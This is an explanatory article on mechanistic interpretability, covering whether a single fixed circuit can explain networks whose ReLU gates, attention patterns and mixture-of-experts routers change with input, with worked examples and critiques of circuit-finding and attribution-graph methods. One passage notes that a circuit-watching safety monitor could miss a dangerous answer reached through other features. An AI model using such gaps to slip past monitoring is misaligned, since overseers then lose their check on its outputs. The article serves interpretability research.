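# Can one static circuit describe a model whose wiring depends on context?

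## What are circuits, and what would make one static?

In mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it, a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A circuit is static if researchers offer it as the explanation of that behaviour on every input in a stated range, such as every sentence of a certain form. Whether they are right to do so is an open question, because the paths that carry a signal through a network can differ from one input to the next, even though its weights stay the same after training.

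### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens next. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's vector and to which every layer adds its output. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Two kinds of component, rather than the stream itself, do the processing, and both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it.

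Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns proportions to that position and the earlier ones, mixes their vectors in those proportions, transforms the mixture, and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends" to a token when the proportion for that token is large. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives a token with a higher logit a higher probability of coming next.

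Because the stream is a sum, any component can take in what any earlier component added. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can feed into another. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, a small research model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Some researchers use smaller nodes called features, which are directions in the activations that respond to an interpretable property. Attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt, use features as nodes.

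### A circuit for one task

The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". The model has to choose between John, the subject, and Mary, the indirect object. The task suits circuit research because the right answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, places and sentence templates in a controlled way, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains.

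In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

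A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that name mover heads give to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers that take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled.

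### How researchers test a circuit

The basic test is ablation, which means overwriting a component's output so that it no longer carries information about the input, then observing how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is crude because later components may depend on the output's usual level. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice.

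Activation patching is more selective, because it uses two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. For example, the clean prompt can be the apple sentence, and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its value from the clean run. If the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and the patch raises the corrupted run to 0, that head has restored half of the difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, scales its patching results this way.

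Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components, A and B, that feed a component C. If C needs both, restoring A alone doesn't recover the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact. The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. Patching between a prompt that asks which country Angela Merkel leads and one that asks about Joe Biden finds the components that deal with the person. It misses any component that represents the fact that the answer is a country, because that is true of both prompts.

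To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, here the logit difference, and "empty" stands for the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the full model scores 1. The score can go above 1 when the ablation removes components that worked against the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the empty baseline, and by that measure their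 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A single faithfulness score depends on the kind of ablation used, and changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit, includes several separate tests because of this problem. The score is also usually an average over prompts. If the full model performs equally well on 100 prompts, a circuit that completely explains its behaviour on 80 of them and explains nothing on the other 20 scores 0.8. A circuit that explains four fifths of the behaviour on every prompt gets the same score, so the average can't show whether one circuit covers every prompt.

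A high faithfulness score also doesn't pick out a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues built a smaller IOI circuit without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, and it was about as faithful as the full set of 26. When they removed the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the whole model, the two still behaved alike for most choices of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets whose removal left the circuit's and model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference, because the model had other ways of getting to "Mary" that the circuit lacked.

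For comparing two circuits with each other, the common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each that have 60 in common have a Jaccard index of 0.43, because they share 60 of their 140 distinct edges. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no common edges score 0. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would score about 0.03, so 0.43 can be far above chance even though each circuit has 40 edges that the other lacks.

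A per-prompt circuit comes from the model's computation on a single prompt, while a task circuit comes from pooling the results for many prompts of one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual recipe for a task circuit. It scores every edge on every example, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on examples held back for testing. This recipe returns one circuit for all the examples, even if the model used different heads for one half of them than for the other.

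### Three things "static" can mean

Calling a circuit static can mean that its weights are fixed, that it always uses the same connections, or that it always performs the same computation.

Every trained model has fixed weights. GPT-2 small applies the same weights to the apple sentence as to a recipe or a line of code, so fixed weights cannot show that a particular part of the network matters on a given input. Whether it matters depends on the network's gates, which are the parts whose values change with the input and control how strongly other paths pass their signals.

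If a circuit's connections are fixed, the same heads and edges matter on every input in the range. This could easily be false. Researchers can check it by finding circuits on different inputs and computing their Jaccard index. They can also run a transfer test, which measures the faithfulness of a circuit found on one set of inputs when it is applied to another.

A computation is fixed if the model follows the same steps on every input, even if different components carry them out. For IOI, the steps would be to drop the repeated name and output the other. Such a computation is called a mechanism, and different sets of connections may carry out the same mechanism.

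A circuit's connections and its computation can each change without the other. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) scores a circuit's robustness by the Jaccard index between its edges before and after a change to the dataset. This is a reasonable measure of whether the connections are stable, but it does not measure whether the computation is.

Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits with no parts in common, each of which is enough to produce the answer. If a researcher finds the two circuits in separate searches, both will be perfectly faithful and their Jaccard index will be 0, even though they perform the same computation. GPT-2 small has some of this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads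 took over the copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in larger models that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, and they conclude that different edges are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

The IOI circuit also shows how one connection can serve two computations. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one marking the name to avoid, such as "John", and one marking the position to avoid, whatever name is there. On ordinary IOI sentences the two signals give the same answer. Wang and colleagues could separate them only by constructing inputs on which they conflict, and found that position counts for more. A list of edges would look the same if the model relied on the name alone, the position alone, or a blend that varied from sentence to sentence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others that found such variation,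 with the same name mover head keeping its role across IOI templates while the signals it carries differ completely.

Whether a variation counts as a different computation depends partly on how the computation is described. Suppose a unit C switches on when at least two of its three inputs, A, B and D, are on. C then needs both A and B when D is off, but only one of them when D is on. A researcher who studied prompts with D off and then prompts with D on would report two mechanisms using the same edges from A and B. Someone who varied all three inputs would report one mechanism, a majority vote. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who claims that the computation is fixed has to specify what it is and which inputs it holds for.

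### Why the range of inputs matters

Nobody can check a circuit on every prompt, and much of an explanation's value is in covering the prompts nobody checked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that most need mechanistic methods. One example is a monitor that watches a model's circuits as it writes and stops it when, say, features for explosives activate features for a particular chemical. Such a monitor depends on fixed connections. If an unfamiliar phrasing led to the same dangerous answer through other features, a monitor that checked only the original connections would miss it. The evidence behind circuits does not by itself justify relying on them in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts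 that produced them and imply nothing about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

The IOI circuit gives a small example of what can happen just outside the range. Its procedure depends on exactly one name occurring twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle, "Mary had a good day", to repeat the other name as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Knowing the circuit had helped the researchers find a weakness, but it did not explain what the model was doing on the new sentences. There, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern the original analysis had not covered.

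## How can fixed weights give wiring that changes with the input?

When the extra sentence about Mary led GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads to attend to a different word, the model's weights stayed the same and only its gates changed. The units in MLP layers and the attention patterns of the heads both act as gates. Many recent models also have a router, which selects the blocks of weights to run on each token.

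### Units that switch on and off

The simplest gate is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write it as the incoming signal multiplied by a gate that is 1 when the signal is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole layer, we can put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D(x). A network with one hidden layer then computes

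$$y = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1\,x$$

if we leave out the constant terms. The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are the same for every input, and only D(x) varies. If x changes without pushing any unit across its threshold, D(x) stays as it was and the network multiplies x by a single fixed matrix. When a unit does cross its threshold, one entry of D(x) flips and the network applies a different matrix.

In a deeper network, every path from an input to the output goes through one unit in each hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh show that the output is a sum over all these paths. Each path contributes its input value times the weights and gates along it, so one closed gate makes its contribution zero. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each has 18 paths, and the input values determine which of them are active.

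This view of networks is older than research on language-model circuits. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite 2014 work in which Srivastava and colleagues recorded which units were on for each example and found that the patterns were much more similar within a class than between classes. They also discuss 2019 work in which Fiat and colleagues separated the gates from the weights in networks with one hidden layer and tested whether ReLU networks succeed mainly because their weights are trained.

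Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of what a network learns is stored in its gates. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and froze a copy of it. They then trained a second network from new random weights, using the frozen copy's gates in place of its own. It classified 79.68% of the test images correctly, against 80.32% for an ordinary network. With gates from an untrained network, accuracy was only 67%. The experiment shows that learning which paths to open is a large part of what training does. Their conclusion that the gates store almost all the useful information is too strong, because weights trained with random gates still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing.

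*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the same networks geometrically. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and within each region the network applies one linear map plus a constant. Each region is identified by a list of ones and zeros that shows which units are passing signals. Two regions that share a boundary differ in a single unit, so their maps are usually similar, and a circuit can still work after an input crosses the boundary.

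Black and colleagues found some support for this in language models. They grouped activations from GPT-2 small using only the on-off lists, and many groups had a clear theme. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. They also found directions that seemed to keep their meaning across all regions of a layer, so a change of gates doesn't necessarily change what a feature represents.

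GPT-2 and most later language models use smooth variants of ReLU, whose gates can take intermediate values. Most entries of D(x) are then fractions, and the network's behaviour changes gradually rather than at sharp boundaries.

### A network that reverses its output

A network with two hidden units is enough to show what changing gates do to a circuit. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, let c be a context that is either 0 or 1, and let

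$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x + c - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - c), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

For x = 0.6, the two contexts give:

| | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal into h₁ | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Signal into h₂ | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The same happens for every x in the range. When c = 1, h₁ receives x and h₂ receives x − 1, which is never positive, so y = x. When c = 0, the units swap roles and y = −x.

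A researcher who studied only inputs with c = 1 would find a circuit from x through h₁ to y, while one who studied only inputs with c = 0 would find a circuit from x through h₂ to y. The two circuits share no edges (their Jaccard index is 0), and x has opposite effects on y in them.

Pooling the contexts makes the problem worse. Raising x by 0.1 raises y by 0.1 in one context and lowers it by 0.1 in the other. If the contexts are equally common, the average effect of x is zero, which is wrong for both. Averaging each path separately gives +0.5 through h₁ and −0.5 through h₂. These averages do show that both units matter, but neither context has a path of half strength.

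A circuit that contains x, c and both units is exact in both contexts. It needs c to control the units' gates, even though c adds nothing of its own to the output. (When c = 1, it only cancels the −1 in h₁.) If we keep x and both units but mean-ablate c by fixing it at 0.5, both units receive x − 0.5, their outputs are equal, and y is 0 for every x.

So a network whose active paths depend on context can still have a static description if that description includes the gates and whatever sets them. Here we can shorten it to y = (2c − 1)x, which copies x and uses c to choose its sign. This formula can fail outside the stated range. If x = 2 and c = 1, both units are on, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the network and the circuit with its thresholds both output 1, while the formula gives 2.

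### What it costs to include the gates

In this example, describing both contexts takes only one more input and one more unit than describing either one. For a larger network, the length of the description depends on how we write it. One way is to list every region with its own linear map. A network of N ReLU units has up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Fewer patterns occur in practice, but Black and colleagues note that the number of regions still grows exponentially as units are added.

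Describing one region is much easier. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, for a network with N units, 2N linear inequalities are enough to define the region for any given pattern, so 200 are enough for 100 units. We can therefore state exactly where a single linear circuit holds, even though we can't list all the circuits.

The other way is to state the rule for each gate once, which takes only N thresholds and the weights that feed them. But doing this for every unit reproduces the whole network. A static circuit is useful only if it is much smaller than the model, which requires that few gates matter in the stated range and that few components control them. The second requirement can be hard to meet because each gate depends on signals that have passed through earlier gates, so a circuit that must include whatever controls its gates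 tends to grow backwards through the network.

Accounting for the gates meant replacing feature directions that are valid everywhere with ones that are valid only locally, and Black and colleagues were not sure that the gain was worth it. They hoped to work with groups of similar regions instead of single regions. The fewer groups a behaviour needs, the more work this saves.

### Attention as a gate between positions

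An attention head has a gate on every path from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues separate the head's weights into two products, which do different jobs. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's output at position i is

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The query-key product, W_QᵀW_K, scores each pair of positions, and the softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. These proportions, Aᵢⱼ, are the gates that determine where information comes from. The output-value product, W_O W_V, is the same matrix for every input and determines what the head takes from a position and how it adds this to the destination.

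Suppose a name mover head in the IOI circuit gives "Mary" a score of 2 and "John" a score of 0, and ignore all other words. The softmax gives "Mary" 88% of the attention and "John" 12%, so the head mostly copies "Mary". If the scores were swapped, the same output-value weights would mostly copy "John". The S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing these gates, as c does in the two-unit network.

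If we hold the attention pattern fixed, the head becomes linear, which is why attribution graphs freeze attention patterns before tracing a prompt. But keeping the output-value matrix fixed while the pattern varies is a design choice. *RoVE* (2026) proposes a form of attention that rotates the transferred vector according to the distance between two tokens, so the effective output-value matrix depends on that distance.

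A head can follow one rule and still connect different positions on different prompts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which an earlier token holds an address and some content, called the payload, and a later token holds a pointer. The query-key weights give a high score where the pointer matches the address, and the output-value weights then copy the payload. A circuit drawn as edges between token positions changes whenever the relevant word moves, but a circuit stated as the rule "find the matching address and copy what is there" stays the same. As with c, the circuit must then include the components that produce the pointer and the address.

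The gates of a head also depend on one another. Because the proportions add up to 1, a new word with a high score reduces the attention to all the other words, even if their scores stay the same. A circuit found on short prompts can therefore weaken on longer ones that add a high-scoring word.

### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in most or all of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A router, which is usually a single matrix, multiplies the token's vector to produce a score for each expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

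$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is a weight that the model calculates from the router's scores. Every other expert has a gate of exactly zero. The experts also contain gates of their own. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes a common design in which each expert multiplies the token's vector by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and uses it to scale the other.

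Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each. For each token, it runs eight experts per layer, using about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, and the model makes this choice again in every layer.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed the colon token through this model. They had language models write text with colons before a type in computer code, before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. For 500 of these colons, they recorded the top-scoring expert in each of the 48 layers. The colons in each role followed a visibly different bundle of paths. The router's weights were the same throughout, but attention had already added information about the context to each colon's vector, so the router received different inputs.

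This evidence is a set of plots that show only one of the eight experts that run in each layer, and the plots don't measure how far the bundles differ. Ye and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and grouped tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another had words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

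To find out what determines a token's path, Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into the part that can affect the router's scores and the part that can't. The split is exact because the router is linear. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, vectors have 2,048 dimensions and the router has 128 rows, so at most 128 dimensions can affect the scores. When they clustered gpt-oss-20b's tokens by the part that affects routing, a sample of ten tokens from a cluster contained 4.3 different tokens on average. Clustering by the other part gave 1.1, so most samples were a single token repeated. The routing signal therefore seems to reflect a token's function more than its identity. But an automated rater found at least 95% of both kinds of cluster interpretable, so the experiment does not show that only the routing part produces meaningful groups.

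The signal also changes quickly with depth. A simple classifier given the part of the vector that affects routing could identify the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Given the other part, it could identify the next layer's top expert at least 65% of the time. A circuit that explains the routing in one layer may therefore explain little of the routing in the next.

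### Changing the route on purpose

Observing that paths differ doesn't show that the differences affect the output. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether they do by intervening on the router and the experts. Their small models had 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to a single direction in the token's vector and adds a single direction to the output. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts nearest in direction to the token.

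One intervention moved the token's position in this space towards an expert associated with words like "before" and "after", without changing any expert's weights. On prompts suited to time words, the total probability of those words rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Across 44 varied prompts, the median increase was 321%, and the probability rose on 98% of them. This is direct evidence that gates alone can change what a model predicts.

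When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked an expert for places, the probability of place words fell by 23% on relevant prompts. Blocking an expert for time lowered the probability of time words by 34%. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert out of 1,024 is unlikely to be in use. Rewriting an expert's output is a better test. When they replaced the output direction of the place expert, the probability of place words fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on others.

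They also compared the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank", and reported that 86% of the experts differed. The model selects four experts at each step, so 86% means that the two phrases shared one of seven distinct experts. The figure therefore rests on very few experts and one pair of phrases. Most experts were also hard to label. By manual inspection, about 15% were clear specialists and 65% mixed several meanings. Production models have far more complex experts, so they may be harder to control in this way.

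### Can one description of the router cover every input?

In one sense, a static circuit can describe wiring that changes with the input, and it can do so with few parameters. The router in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B is a matrix of 128 by 2,048 numbers. The 48 routers total about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model, and they determine the routing exactly for any vector they receive. A circuit can't keep only the rows for its own experts, though, because whether an expert runs depends on how its score compares with the other experts' scores. It can drop out because another expert's score went up.

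Including the router's choices can also make a description of the experts more accurate without making it larger. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained sets of features to reconstruct the expert outputs in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google. When each expert had its own set, the features explained 51.8% of the variance. When they shuffled which set went with which expert, keeping the number and size of the features the same, the features explained 38.7%. Some of this gain arises simply because each expert's outputs occupy at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the features preserve the model's behaviour.

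A matrix of numbers is exact, but a person can't tell from it when an expert will run. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried to describe when each expert runs in gpt-oss-20b and in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had only one subject, its features would all fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert, for example, handled both C and C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs. A description of an expert that covers all inputs therefore has to list largely unrelated cases.

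Lasy and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well such descriptions work. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and is lowered by both false alarms and misses. A classifier that used the features to predict each expert's selection scored 0.73 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 on OLMoE. It used activations from before the layer's attention step, so it lacked any information that attention adds before the router runs. A language model then turned 45 features per expert into a plain English description, which another model used to predict when the expert would run. These descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60. Lists of the tokens that most often go to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. The English descriptions are clearly informative, but on gpt-oss-20b more than half of the passages they flagged were ones that the expert never handled.

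A simpler rule may explain the long lists. Ahrac and colleagues show that training pushes a router's weights for an expert, and the expert's own input weights, along the directions of the tokens sent to that expert. The router's weights should therefore come to resemble a summary of those tokens. To test this, they trained a model of about 1 billion parameters with no learned router. Each expert kept a running average of the vectors it had received, and each new token went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with an adjustment to keep the load even. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router.

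"Send each token to the experts that have handled similar tokens" is a single rule that applies to every input. It can be stated in one sentence, but using it requires an average for every expert, which takes as many numbers as the learned router had. Ahrac and colleagues trained a new model with this rule, so their result shows that the rule is good enough to build a model on, not that existing routers follow it exactly. The extra error was largest on rare tokens and on tokens that fell between experts, so a circuit that used this rule in place of the real router would be least reliable on those tokens.

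Their results also suggest that the part of a token's vector that controls its route carries content the experts use. In OLMoE, they kept the choice of experts fixed and removed the direction that the router responds to from the selected experts' inputs. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's error at least 1.6 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction did. So a circuit can't ignore that part of the vector once the route is known.

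## What does an attribution graph show about a single prompt?

An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Each of the model's gates has only one value on that prompt, so we can record those values and trace only the signals that passed through the gates. A circuit for many inputs has to describe how the gates depend on the input, which can make it very large.

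*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which they developed at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings.

### Replacing the MLP layers

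Single neurons in an MLP layer often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues wanted nodes that are easier to interpret. They used a transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the layer's neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the output.

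In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a ReLU that stays at zero until the signal passes a learned threshold. Training penalises prediction errors and having many active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

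Replacing all the MLP outputs with these predictions gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's answers. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

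### Making the copy exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and make two corrections to the replacement model.

The first correction adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The second freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the measures of size that vectors are divided by before a layer uses them) at their values from the original run. With both corrections, the copy has exactly the same activations and output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to the open Qwen-3 models, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

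Freezing also makes the connections between features linear, because attention heads with fixed patterns are linear and normalisation becomes division by a constant. The features' own thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The signal that reaches a feature's threshold is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which are features, input tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the weight of the edge between them:

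$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The source's activation is aₛ, and w sums all the linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads' output-value matrices.

Suppose a feature for "Mary" has an activation of 5 and reaches a target feature through one head. The head gives "Mary" 88% of its attention, and its output-value matrix passes on 0.4 for each unit of activation. Then w is 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.352, and the edge is 5 × 0.352 = 1.76. On a prompt where the head gave "Mary" only 12% of its attention, the edge would be 0.24. The model's weights would be the same, but w would change because it includes gates such as the head's attention. Only the part of w that runs straight along the residual stream, called the virtual weight, is the same on every prompt.

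### From millions of edges to a readable graph

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If P is the matrix of these scaled edges, P² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, P³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

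$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune an attribution graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues have the 18-layer model finish the acronym of a made-up organisation, the "National Digital Analytics Group", after the letter N. The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at the output "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

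### How well does the graph match the model?

To check a graph, researchers change some features in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as we would expect if the paths are separate.

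These tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns frozen, so a direct effect was almost certain to appear because the change travelled along the same linear path that defined the edge. They point out that the real test is whether effects continue down the chain, so that suppressing A weakens B, which in turn weakens C. They also usually picked the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

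They also ran two broader checks. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. Both rankings ignored signs, so the result supports the graphs' account of which features affect which others, but doesn't test whether the graphs correctly show each effect as an increase or a decrease.

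The second check compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, again with frozen attention. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, faster in the size of the effects than in their direction. A graph is therefore more reliable over a few layers than over many.

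Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a function near one point and can be far off elsewhere. The comparison is generous, because even a straight-line Taylor approximation matches the function's slope at that point as well as its value, while the error terms guarantee only the value. Suppose part of an MLP computes the absolute value of x, and the transcoder has learned 0.5x for positive inputs. At x = 2, the transcoder gives 1, so the error term is 1 and the total is correct. If x rises to 3, the error term stays at 1, so the local replacement model gives 2.5 instead of 3. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)faithfulness*, also uses the absolute value function to show that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism.

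Real transcoders have this problem too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the slopes of a transcoder and the real MLP in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. It used Jacobians, which list how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this match came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

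Many features also depended on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each on the same layer, only 13.7% of activations came from features with a close match in the other run. Retraining could therefore produce a graph with mostly different nodes for the same prompt. These were single-layer transcoders, and the Jacobian test covers only very small changes, so the figures do not apply directly to Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

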